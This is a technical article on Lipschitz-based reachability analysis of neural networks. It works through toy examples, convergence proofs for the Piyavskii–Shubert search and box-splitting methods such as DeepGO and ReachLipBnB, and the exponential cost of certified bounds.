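# Lipschitz-based reachability analysis of neural networks and its provable guarantees

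## What reachability analysis asks and what makes an answer a guarantee

Reachability analysis aims to determine which outputs a neural network can produce over a given set of inputs. The set is usually infinite, so running the network on individual inputs cannot cover every case, yet a network that steers a vehicle or reads a medical image may need to work correctly on all of them. Lipschitz-based methods run the network on a finite number of inputs and use a proved limit on how fast the output can change to bound the outputs between them.

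A feed-forward network, in which data pass through the layers once and in order, is a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most popular is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The input set X is usually a box, with a lower and upper limit for each input coordinate. A box suits images because every pixel is a brightness between 0 and 1, and an analyst can fix most pixels and let a few vary. The reachable set is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X.

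The set of reachable outputs can have a complicated shape in m dimensions, and most applications don't need all of it. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, apply a second function o to the network's m outputs to get one score, w(x) = o(f(x)). They then look for the minimum and maximum of w over the box X. These two values give the score's full range, because w is continuous and a box has no gaps, so w takes every value in between. An algorithm that finds minima is enough, since the maximum of w is minus the minimum of −w.

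Two toy networks, each with one input and two ReLUs, make this concrete on the interval [−1, 1]:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

V is |x|, with range [0, 1]. T is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls with slope −1 to 0 at x = 1, so its range is [0, 0.5]. Both ranges are easy to read from a graph. A network with many inputs and thousands of ReLUs can't be graphed this way, and its score has many local minima that are not the global minimum. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes the exact problem as generally intractable, which is why most methods compute provable bounds on the extremes.

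### Robustness and control as range problems

The simplest score is one of the network's outputs, such as its confidence in a particular label. The minimum is then the lowest confidence that any input in the box can produce.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the largest. For an input with true label y, the classifier is robust over a surrounding box if y has the largest score at every point in the box. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) define the margin h(x) as the minimum of f_y(x) − f_i(x) over all classes i other than y, so the network is robust exactly when the minimum of h over the box is above zero. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) compute the same differences by adding one linear layer to the end of the network, so that only their signs need checking. They count a tie as safe, unlike Zhou and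 colleagues. Ruan and colleagues use the maximum of f_i(x) − f_y(x) instead, which must not exceed zero. Their printed formula includes i = y, so the maximum is never below zero, and any upper bound that isn't exact will be above zero and can't confirm safety. Excluding the true class fixes this.

A controller adds a feedback loop. The network takes the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and returns a command. The machine's dynamics then turn the state and command into the next state. Together, the network and dynamics define a single map g from each state to the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bounds each coordinate of g over a box of starting states. These bounds form a new box containing every possible next state, and the method repeats from that box. Entesari and Fazlyab instead maximise the next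 state along several chosen directions to get a polyhedron around the reachable states. If none of these enclosures touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe at those time steps.

Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. To show that it falls, they again check the sign of a score over a box, where the score is the function's change in one step. This change approaches zero near the target, so the simplified check that Li and colleagues give accepts any change below a small positive threshold.

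Verification tools read such problems in a standard format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly contest in which each instance consists of a network, limits on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. The output condition describes a violation of the property, so for robustness it lists the ways in which some other class could score highest. A tool proves the property by showing that no input within the limits produces an output that meets the condition, and refutes it by finding an input that does.

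### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The obvious way to look for a violation is to try inputs, either at random or with a gradient attack. The attack starts at some point in the box, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. If the margin reaches zero or less, the attack has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm with a single run of the network. If the margin stays positive, the box may still contain a violation that the attack missed.

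T is a small example of how a gradient-based attack can miss a violation. Suppose the requirement is T(x) < 0.4, which is false near x = 0.5. T is flat to the left of zero, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. The largest value it finds is 0, although T reaches 0.5. Restarting from random points fixes this particular case, because a start between 0 and 1 leads to the peak.

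Restarts do not fix the problem in general. Zhou and colleagues planted a counterexample in each of ten input boxes for each of 26 small networks, then trained the networks to misclassify the planted points while classifying other inputs correctly. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, as well as AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. The attacks succeeded in 54 of the 260 boxes and found nothing in the other 206, though each of those also contained a counterexample. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly, inside boxes with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.5. Because the researchers trained these networks to defeat attacks, the results do not estimate how often attacks fail on ordinary networks.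 But even one such case shows that a failed attack does not prove a network safe.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes auditing, which searches for violations, from verification, which certifies that none exists and requires much more computation.

### Sound, complete, and accurate to a tolerance

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it eventually proves the property or finds a counterexample in every case.

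Definitions of "complete" vary. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property, and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, uses much the same definition. By that definition, a gradient attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it isn't sound. For a sound verifier that always halts, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since under this one any property it fails to prove must be false.

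Many sound methods compute an over-approximation, a set that provably contains the reachable set and may contain extra points. The usual reason, given in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), is that exact verification is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. If all of the larger set meets the requirement, then so does every real output. But when every real output meets the requirement and some of the extra points do not, the over-approximation cannot prove it. For example, a method that encloses the outputs of T in [−1, 1] proves T(x) ≤ 1 but not T(x) ≤ 0.6, which is also true, because the enclosure includes values such as 0.9 that T never takes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the resulting false alarms, in which a method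 reports a violating input but running the network on that input shows that it satisfies the requirement. The common remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, discards those that already pass and splits the rest again.

Numerical searches also need a rule for stopping. They halt once the proved lower and upper bounds on the quantity they seek are within a tolerance ε of each other. For a range, the result should be an interval [l, u] with

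min w − ε ≤ l ≤ min w and max w ≤ u ≤ max w + ε.

The first and last inequalities keep the interval tight, and the middle two ensure that it is sound. Ruan and colleagues' definition includes only the first and last, so the interval [0.2, 0.3] would satisfy it for T even though T takes values well outside that interval. Their algorithm does keep its lower bound below the true minimum if the Lipschitz constant is valid, so the omission is in the definition and not in the idea behind the method.

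A tolerance also weakens completeness. If the maximum of T(x) is 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a search can prove T(x) ≤ 0.52, because its upper bound will be at most 0.51. But it may never prove or disprove T(x) ≤ 0.5, because no input exceeds 0.5 and the upper bound can stay slightly above it.

Rounding error caused a related difficulty for competition organisers. Their earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 0.5 would pass as a counterexample to T(x) ≤ 0.5, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts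 against a tool that proved the property.

All these definitions treat the network as an exact function of real numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a deployed network computes a different function because it runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a proof about the exact function does not necessarily hold for the deployed network.

### Lipschitz constants

A score w is Lipschitz continuous on X if some number K satisfies, for all x and y in X,

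|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Any such K is a Lipschitz constant of w on X, and the smallest is the best constant. The same inequality, rearranged, bounds the score all around a point y at which someone has run the network:

w(y) − K·‖x − y‖ ≤ w(x) ≤ w(y) + K·‖x − y‖.

For T with K = 1, a single run at x = 0 gives T(0) = 0. Every point of [−1, 1] is within 1 of 0, so all outputs lie in [−1, 1], the same loose enclosure as before. Running the network at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 instead gives outputs 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Every point of the interval is within 0.25 of one of these inputs, so the enclosure shrinks to [−0.25, 0.5]. The upper end is already exact, but tightening the lower end takes more runs.

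The smallest valid Lipschitz constant depends on the input set. For T, it is 1 on [−1, 1] but 0 on [−1, 0], where T is flat. A local constant, which holds only on a stated set, can therefore be much smaller than a global constant, which holds for all inputs.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it for any choice of norms. For a smooth score, it equals the largest size of the gradient over the set, measured in the dual of the norm used for distance. For Euclidean distance, the gradient's size is its Euclidean length. For the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

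The choice of norm can matter a lot on a box. For example, a score that returns the first of n inputs has a smallest Lipschitz constant of 1 in both the maximum and Euclidean norms. But the distance from the centre of a box with half-width r to a corner is r in the maximum norm and √n·r in the Euclidean norm, so for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the Euclidean bound is 28 times as wide. For the sum of all the inputs, the two bounds coincide. Entesari and Fazlyab accept the Euclidean corner distance in their own bound for boxes because the methods they use to certify constants work mainly in that norm.

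A K larger than necessary only loosens the bounds, but one that is too small can make them false. For example, estimating K for T from samples in [−1, 0] would give 0, and the inequality would then wrongly imply that T is zero everywhere. A guarantee therefore needs a certified constant, meaning one proven to be at least as large as the best constant. Computing the best constant is rarely feasible. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate it well for every ReLU network.

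Lipschitz optimisation is one of three main families of methods for the range problem. Linear bound propagation encloses each non-linear unit between two straight lines and carries these through the layers to bound the output. Mixed-integer programming describes a ReLU network exactly, using linear constraints and an integer variable that marks each ReLU as on or off, and a general-purpose solver does the optimisation. Lipschitz optimisation needs only a valid K and the ability to run the network. It chooses where to run the network next to narrow the gap between a lower and an upper bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classes the guarantee from Lipschitz optimisation as converging bounds, rather than a yes-or-no answer or a one-sided bound, and gives Ruan and colleagues' tool DeepGO as the example.

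## Proof of convergence for a network with one varying input

Suppose one input of a network, such as a single pixel of an image, varies over an interval [a, b] while the others stay fixed. The score w is then a function of a single number, and the distance between two inputs is |x − y| in any of the usual norms. Piyavskii and Shubert described a method for finding the minimum of such a function in 1972. Ruan and colleagues use it as the core of DeepGO.

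### The sawtooth and the search

Each run of the network at a point y gives a lower bound on the score everywhere else, w(x) ≥ w(y) − K·|x − y|. The graph of this bound is a tent with its peak at the measured score and sides of slope K. The method keeps the highest of these bounds at each x:

H(x) = max over evaluated points y of w(y) − K·|x − y|

H looks like the edge of a saw. Its peaks touch w at the evaluated points, and between each pair of neighbours it dips to a single lowest point. For neighbours p < q, that lowest point is where the line falling from p meets the line rising to q. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives*, equate the two lines to get its position and height:

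x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K·(q − p)/2

Finding the minimum of H therefore takes no optimisation at all, just a comparison of one height z per gap. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the network at a and b, and compute z for the gap between them.
2. Choose the gap with the lowest z, and run the network at the position x of that low point.
3. The new point splits the gap in two. Compute z for each half, and leave all other gaps as they were.
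4. Set the lower bound l to the lowest z over all gaps, and the upper bound u to the lowest score measured so far. Stop if u − l ≤ ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

The upper bound requires no theory because the network produces the score u at some input, but the lower bound depends entirely on K.

In step 3, if the old low point had height z* and the network returns the score w* there, both new low points have height (z* + w*)/2. This follows from a relation that Ruan and colleagues derive in their analysis of running time. Each evaluation therefore raises the bound on its gap halfway to the measured score, so a higher score raises it more.

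### A run on V

The toy network V(x) = |x| has its minimum, 0, at x = 0, and its smallest Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is 1. Suppose the analyst has only proved the upper bound K = 2.

| Evaluations so far | Newest point | Score there | Upper bound u | Lower bound l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |

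The third evaluation finds the exact minimum because the example is symmetric, and the later evaluations serve only to prove that no lower value exists. The fourth leaves l unchanged, because the gaps on either side of zero have equally low points and the search has evaluated a point in only one of them. After nine evaluations l is −0.03125. After thirteen it is about −0.0078, and the search stops if ε = 0.01.

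With K = 1, the same search needs three evaluations. The scores at −1 and 1 give l = 0, and the run at x = 0 returns 0, so the bounds are equal. V drops by 1 between −1 and 0, which is the most that K = 1 allows over that distance, so V must be linear between those points. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) discuss this effect in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, and regard exact knowledge of the best constant as mainly a theoretical curiosity when the function is unknown.

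### Why the gap closes

The proof has to show that l never exceeds the true minimum, that the bounds never get worse, and that u − l eventually falls to ε.

If K is at least the best constant, every tent lies on or below w. H then does too, so its lowest point can't be above the lowest point of w. The true minimum therefore lies between l and u at every stage, and stopping the search early still gives valid, though wider, bounds.

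The bounds also never get worse, because an extra tent never lowers H and an extra score never raises u. Ruan and colleagues make the stronger claim that l rises strictly at every step, and this is where they use their assumption that K is strictly greater than the best constant. Let q be the right-hand neighbour of the new point y. The old low point lay on the line rising to q, so z* = w(q) − K·(q − y). Since w changes by strictly less than K times the distance, w(y) is above z*. Both new low points are halfway between w(y) and z*, so they are above z* too.

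That argument is correct for the gap just split, but not for l, which is the minimum over all gaps. At the fourth evaluation of V, for example, l stayed at −0.5 because a second gap was tied for lowest. This error is harmless because the search works through tied gaps one at a time. K can also equal the best constant rather than exceed it. The new score may then equal z*, but in that case the search has measured a score equal to its own lower bound and has finished.

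The last part of the published proof has a more serious flaw. Ruan and colleagues argue that l converges to the true minimum because it increases and is bounded above by that minimum. An increasing bounded sequence does converge, but its limit may be smaller than the bound. For example, the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on is bounded above by 2 but converges to 1. For the upper bound, they assume that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval. This assumption fails on V with K = 2. By the ninth evaluation, the search has run the network at −0.4375, and the low point between −1 and −0.4375 has risen to about 0.156. The search only splits gaps whose low point is at or below the true minimum, which is 0, so it never evaluates another point between −1 and −0.4375. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) repeat the "increasing and bounded" argument in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis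 on Deep Neural Networks*, which presents a successor tool called DeepAgn.

The conclusion is nevertheless true. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and colleagues, 2020) proves it with a short argument for maxima, adapted here to minima. Suppose the gap u − l is still larger than ε, and the search is about to evaluate a new point y.

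- At y, the sawtooth has height l, because the search always picks the lowest point.
- At any earlier point p, the sawtooth has height w(p), which is at least u and so more than l + ε.
- The sawtooth has slope at most K, so a height difference of more than ε takes a distance of more than ε/K.

So until the search stops, each new point is more than ε/K away from every earlier one. An interval of length b − a has room for fewer than 1 + K·(b − a)/ε such points, so the search must stop. For V with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the search must stop within 400 evaluations, and the actual run took 13.

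Ruan and colleagues came close to repairing the proof themselves. In the same running-time analysis, they note that, before the search stops, each new low point is more than ε/2 above the one it replaces. After enough splits, every low point is therefore above the true minimum, and the search can't choose it again. This proves that the search ends, but on its own it gives a poor estimate of how long it takes, because the number of gaps can double with each round of splitting. Their stated conclusion, that running time is linear in the length of the interval, needs the spacing argument.

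Both arguments require ε to be positive. On V with K = 2, l rises through −0.5, −0.125, −0.03125 and so on, with its distance to 0 shrinking to a quarter at each step, so it never reaches 0. DeepGO's definition permits ε = 0, but this search would then run forever.

### If K is too small

The proof above assumes that K is a proved Lipschitz constant and stays fixed during the run. Proving such a constant is a separate problem, and the proof does not cover DeepGO's optional rule for re-estimating K from the scores seen so far. If K is too small, the search can return a false result without warning. For example, the other toy network, T, is 0 at both ends of [−1, 1] and reaches 0.5 in between. Its maximum can be found by minimising −T. With K = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the two endpoint scores give a lower bound of −0.1 and an upper bound of 0 on the minimum of −T. The gap between the bounds equals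 ε, so the search stops at once and wrongly reports that T never exceeds 0.1.

Choosing the points more carefully does not solve this problem. In the first version of their paper, Bouttier and colleagues show that without prior quantitative knowledge of a function's smoothness, no algorithm can take ε as input and stop by itself with a guaranteed answer. Whatever points it evaluates before stopping, some function has a tall spike narrow enough to fit between them.

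### How many evaluations a proof takes

A uniform grid would also give a proof. For V with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the grid needs 101 equally spaced points, while the sawtooth search needs 13. Devroye (1978), in *Progressive global random search of continuous functions*, also reports from Shubert's work that the method needs drastically fewer evaluations than a grid if there is one input and the Lipschitz constant is known.

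Someone who already knew V could use nine points instead of thirteen. Placing them at 0, ±0.02, ±0.08, ±0.26 and ±0.8 gives a sawtooth that never dips below −0.01. The search has to find good points as it goes, and *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm* (1988) limits how many evaluations this takes. If the best possible algorithm needs n evaluations to get its bound within ε of the true optimum, Piyavskii's needs at most 2n + 1. The limit is 4n + 1 for obtaining a proved near-optimal score together with an input that attains it. Neither limit can be improved. So with one input, a better search rule would help little, and a smaller K is the more promising way to reduce the number of evaluations.

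The value of n depends on the shape of the score. When the search minimises T, again with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the first evaluation, at x = −1, returns the true minimum of 0. The proof then takes 141 evaluations, 127 of them strictly between −1 and 0, where T is flat. On a flat stretch every evaluation returns the same score, so the search can only halve the gaps until no dip deeper than ε fits between neighbouring points. Doubling K roughly doubles the number of evaluations needed there.

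Bachoc and colleagues make this difference between finding and proving precise. They study algorithms that output, after each evaluation, a recommended point and an error certificate, a number that must bound the recommendation's error for every function with the stated constant. In the sawtooth search the certificate is u − l. For one input and a fixed K, an earlier result that they cite bounds the number of evaluations by a constant times the integral over the interval of

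1 / (w(x) − min w + ε).

Inputs with scores near the minimum dominate the integral. At ε = 0.01, the integral is about 9 for V and about 108 for T, roughly proportional to the 13 and 141 evaluations. Bachoc and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to constants and a logarithmic factor. It holds even for an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the function, because a certificate has to account for every other function with the same Lipschitz constant and the same values at the evaluated points.

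Engineers would most like to certify a network whose score barely changes with the input, but the search gets the least help from measured scores on such a network. Only a smaller K helps, and a flat score allows one if someone can prove that it is a valid Lipschitz constant.

### What the reported interval means

When the search stops, it has two estimates of the minimum, u and l, but only l is a certified lower bound. The lowest score found, u, is a real output of the network, but other outputs may be lower. This is easy to miss on V because the search happened to evaluate x = 0, where the minimum lies. If the interval is [−1, 0.8] instead, with K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the search stops after three evaluations with u = 0.05 and l = −0.425. Since V(0) = 0, it would be false to report that the score never falls below 0.05, while −0.425 is a valid but loose lower bound.

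The same applies at the top of the range. Minimising −w gives a proved lower bound on −w, and reversing its sign gives a proved upper bound on w. The sound interval runs from the proved lower bound on w to this upper bound. The last line of DeepGO's algorithm leaves it unclear which number to report, since it defines both the lowest height of the sawtooth and a corresponding value of w. If that value is the score at the sawtooth's lowest point, it can't serve as the lower end of the interval, because a measured score is never below the true minimum and is usually above it.

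Neither formal definition requires the interval to contain every reachable score. DeepGO's 2018 definition limits only how loose the interval may be, so it permits one that omits most of the reachable scores. DeepAgn's definition requires each end to lie within ε of the true extreme, above or below. This rules out the worst cases, but it guarantees only accuracy, not soundness. For example, the range of T is [0, 0.5], and with ε = 0.01 the interval [0.01, 0.49] meets this definition while leaving out both extremes.

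An analyst who has only the two-sided guarantee can get a sound interval by moving each end outward by ε. Robustness requires that no wrong class outscore the right one, so the reported upper end for the largest score difference, wrong minus right, must be −ε or lower. If the tool reports the proved bound itself, an upper end of 0 is enough.

According to the abstract of DeepGO's conference paper, all values between the lower and upper bound are reachable. This is true when the bounds are the exact minimum and maximum. Suppose w takes its minimum at p and its maximum at q. As the input moves from p to q, w changes continuously, so it takes every value in between. In a box with many inputs, the same argument works along the straight line from p to q, which stays inside the box.

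The search proves that the network reaches every value between the lowest and highest scores measured, and no value outside the two computed bounds. These two intervals differ by at most ε at each end, and the search doesn't determine which values in those gaps are reachable. Some may not be. After five evaluations of V, for example, the lower bound is −0.125, but V is never negative.

The argument also requires the input set to be connected. If the input to V must lie in [−1, −0.8] or [−0.2, 0], the minimum output is 0 and the maximum is 1, but no permitted input gives 0.5. The proved bounds would still be sound for such a set, but it would no longer be true that the network's output takes every value between the extremes.

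## Several varying inputs: error bounds and exponential cost

The sawtooth search does not carry over directly to several varying inputs. Around each evaluated point y, the bound w(y) − K·‖x − y‖ is now a cone instead of a tent, and the lower bound H is the highest cone at each x. The simple formula for the low point of H between two neighbours exists only for one input. Bachoc and colleagues compare finding the lowest point with several inputs to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest of a set of points. They expect the running time after N evaluations to grow as N raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs n. Practical methods avoid this computation by searching one coordinate at a time or by cutting the input box into smaller boxes.

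### Nested search in DeepGO

DeepGO searches one coordinate at a time. For two inputs, it uses the identity

min over (x₁, x₂) of w(x₁, x₂) = min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

Since φ depends on a single number, the sawtooth search can minimise it, but evaluating φ at one value of x₁ takes a complete sawtooth search over x₂. With n inputs, the searches nest n deep, and only the innermost one runs the network.

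The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for φ, and K is a valid one. Suppose x₂ minimises w for a given x₁. Moving x₁ to x₁′ while keeping x₂ fixed raises w by at most K·|x₁ − x₁′|, so φ(x₁′) exceeds φ(x₁) by at most that amount. The same holds with x₁ and x₁′ swapped.

The inner search stops at a tolerance, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values of φ. Ruan and colleagues show that if the outer tolerance is ε₁ and the inner one is ε₂, the computed bounds are within ε₁ + ε₂ of the true minimum. By induction, the tolerances add in the same way for any number of levels, so using ε/n at each level gives an overall tolerance of ε for n inputs.

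Their proof compares the real search with an ideal one that gets exact values of φ, and assumes that both evaluate the same points. They may not, because each new point depends on the earlier values. A direct argument avoids this assumption. If every value is at most ε₂ too high, lowering all the tents by ε₂ puts them back below φ, so the computed lower bound is at most ε₂ too high. The search still stops, because the spacing argument for one input relies on the slope of the sawtooth and works even if the scores are inexact.

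Soundness depends on which number the inner search returns to the outer search. Take w(x₁, x₂) = |x₂| with x₂ in [−1, 0.8], K = 2 and an inner tolerance of 0.5. Every inner search stops with a lowest score of 0.05 and a proved lower bound of −0.425. If it returns 0.05, an outer search with tolerance 0.04 ends with a lower bound of at least 0.01, which is invalid because the true minimum is 0. Returning −0.425 gives a valid but loose bound. The interval that Ruan and colleagues derive corrects for this error by moving each outer bound outward by the inner tolerance, so a tool whose inner searches return scores has to make that correction before it reports bounds.

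Strict nesting also wastes computation, since each inner search must finish even when its value of x₁ already looks unpromising. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive variant that keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and always continues the most promising one. They state that it still converges but give no separate proof.

### Splitting boxes in ReachLipBnB

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use branch and bound on the input box itself. They run the network at the centre c of each box. No point of the box is further from c than half the diameter, which is the distance between opposite corners, so

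w(c) − (K/2)·diameter ≤ min of w over the box ≤ w(c).

Here K is a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, proved valid using a method called LipSDP. A constant that is valid on the original box is valid on every part of it, so K needs to be computed only once for the whole search.

The search repeats a few steps:

1. Take the boxes with the lowest lower bounds and cut each in half across its longest edge.
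2. Run the network at the new centres and compute the new bounds.
3. Discard every box whose lower bound is above the lowest score found so far.
4. Stop when the lowest score is within ε of the lowest lower bound.

For example, the network w(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ on the unit square, so its minimum there is 0, at a corner. Its smallest valid Lipschitz constant is √2, but suppose the analyst has only proved K = 2. The centre of the square has score 1, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.41 = −0.41. Halving both edges gives four boxes with centre scores 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and lower bounds −0.21, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.79. The search discards the last box because its lower bound is above 0.5, a score the network has already produced.

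Splitting the lowest box in the same way brings the best score down to 0.25 and gives four smaller boxes with lower bounds −0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.40. The search can now discard the box at 0.40 and the two earlier boxes at 0.29. After nine runs of the network, only three small boxes remain, covering 3/16 of the square.

To prove convergence, Entesari and colleagues note that the two bounds on a box differ by at most ε once its diameter is 2ε/K or less, and then rely on a general result on branch and bound. They leave out the following steps. The search always splits the box with the lowest lower bound, which is also the lower bound for the whole problem. If that box has a diameter of at most 2ε/K, its centre score is within ε of the overall lower bound, so the search stops. Until then, every round splits at least one box with a larger diameter. Repeatedly halving the longest edge produces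 only finitely many such boxes, so the search must eventually stop.

An analyst who only wants to know whether w is ever negative can stop earlier. A lower bound of zero or more proves that w is never negative, and a centre with a negative score is a counterexample.

### Searching without K

The box bound requires a proved K, but DIRECT, which Donald Jones and two colleagues published in 1993, splits boxes without one. *The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) reviews how it works and what later researchers changed.

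DIRECT cuts boxes into thirds, so the old centre is also the centre of the middle third and each cut needs only two new evaluations. It considers all positive values of K at once, and cuts a box if some K would give it the lowest bound of any box and that bound is noticeably below the best score so far. When K is small, the boxes with the lowest bounds tend to be those with low scores at their centres. When K is large, they tend to be big, barely explored boxes. Each round therefore usually cuts several boxes.

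One of the largest boxes always qualifies, so the size of the largest box shrinks towards zero and the evaluated points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. If the score is continuous, the lowest value found therefore approaches the true minimum.

DIRECT stops after a preset number of rounds or evaluations, and this convergence does not bound the error at that point. Without a valid K, a deep well could still fit between the evaluated points, just as with one input. Jones and Martins use such a well to prove that any deterministic algorithm that finds the minimum of every continuous function must sample densely everywhere.

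An analyst who proves K separately can still get a guarantee from DIRECT's boxes by taking the lowest value of w(c) − (K/2)·diameter over all of them. With an estimated K, the same formula gives only an estimate. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses GeoRobust, a tool based on DIRECT, to test classifiers on rotated, shifted and rescaled images. GeoRobust has this limitation because it uses the steepest slope between sampled points instead of a proved constant.

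### How many evaluations a proof takes

Suppose every edge of the input box has length 1, and an analyst cuts it into equal small boxes without discarding any. A small box with edge s has diameter s·√n. This must be at most 2ε/K, so s can be at most 2ε/(K√n), and the number of boxes is about

(K√n / 2ε)ⁿ.

For K = 1 and ε = 0.05:

| Varying inputs n | Pieces per edge | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
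| 2 | 14.1 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 16 | 40 | 4 × 10²⁵ |

At a million network runs per second, the computation would take almost five days with eight inputs and more than a trillion years with sixteen. With eight inputs, halving K divides the number of runs by 256.

Nested search does worse on a flat score if it uses the same K at every level. Each level has a tolerance of only ε/n, so each coordinate needs about nK/2ε points instead of √n·K/2ε. For eight inputs, that means 80 points per coordinate and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ runs. The analyst can avoid some of the extra runs by proving a separate, smaller constant for each coordinate, because each level only requires a bound on how fast the score changes along its own coordinate.

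Proving a yes-or-no property can take far less computation than finding a precise range. If a classifier's margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box, splitting it into boxes of diameter 1/K is enough to prove that the margin is never negative. For eight inputs and K = 1, this takes about 4,100 boxes, compared with 4 × 10¹¹ for the precise range.

Discarding boxes can also help enormously, depending on the shape of the score. Bachoc and colleagues take the one-input integral bound, which Hansen and others derived in 1991, and extend it to any number of inputs. For fixed n and K, the number of evaluations that the best certified method needs is roughly proportional to the integral over the box of

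1 / (w(x) − min w + ε)ⁿ,

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Their own algorithm, c.DOO, comes within a constant factor of the integral, and it splits boxes much as ReachLipBnB does. The constants themselves grow exponentially with n, so the integral is useful for comparing scores with the same number of inputs.

On the unit square with ε = 0.05, the integral is 400 for a constant score and about 2.4 for x₁ + x₂. Tightening the tolerance tenfold multiplies the first integral by 100 but only doubles the second. The sum x₁ + x₂ rises steadily away from a single lowest point, so a search can discard most of the square early. Entesari and colleagues saw a similar benefit in an experiment on a control system with two state variables, where tightening the tolerance a hundredfold raised the number of boxes from about 1,100 to 8,800. Uniform splitting would have multiplied the number of boxes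 by 10,000.

Pruning is much less effective when the score stays at its minimum over a region. If that region is a line and the score rises linearly away from it, the integral grows as 1/ε. If the region is k-dimensional, the integral grows as 1/εᵏ. An input that has no effect on the score always creates such a region, because changing it at a minimum leaves the score at the minimum. Jones and Martins report a related effect in DIRECT, although they count the evaluations needed to find a good point, not to prove a bound. DIRECT got within 1% of the minimum of a standard two-variable test function in 51 evaluations. After they added a third variable with no effect on the function, it took 839.

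The worst case for any method that uses only K and the results of running the network is a constant score. If some point of the box is further than ε/K from every evaluated point, a function with the same K and the same measured scores could be more than ε lower there, so the method can't yet certify its answer. The balls of radius ε/K around the evaluated points must therefore cover the whole box, which requires at least as many evaluations as the volume of the box divided by the volume of one ball. For K = 1 and ε = 0.05, this minimum is 128 evaluations for two inputs and about 6.3 billion for eight. Uniform box splitting uses about 65 times as many for eight inputs, so a better choice of points could reduce the number, but no choice can remove the exponential growth.

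Finding the minimum of a constant score takes one evaluation, so all further evaluations are needed only to prove that no lower value exists. For scores in general, Bouttier and colleagues show that the number of evaluations the Piyavskii–Shubert search needs to find a near-optimal point grows only logarithmically with 1/ε in favourable cases.

Bachoc and colleagues' lower bound has one exception, when K is exactly the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. Consider a search for the maximum of K·‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1 that starts at the centre. The function is 0 there, so it cannot exceed K anywhere on the ball. The second evaluation, anywhere on the surface, returns exactly K, so the search can stop. If it used any larger constant, it would have to check the rest of the surface too.

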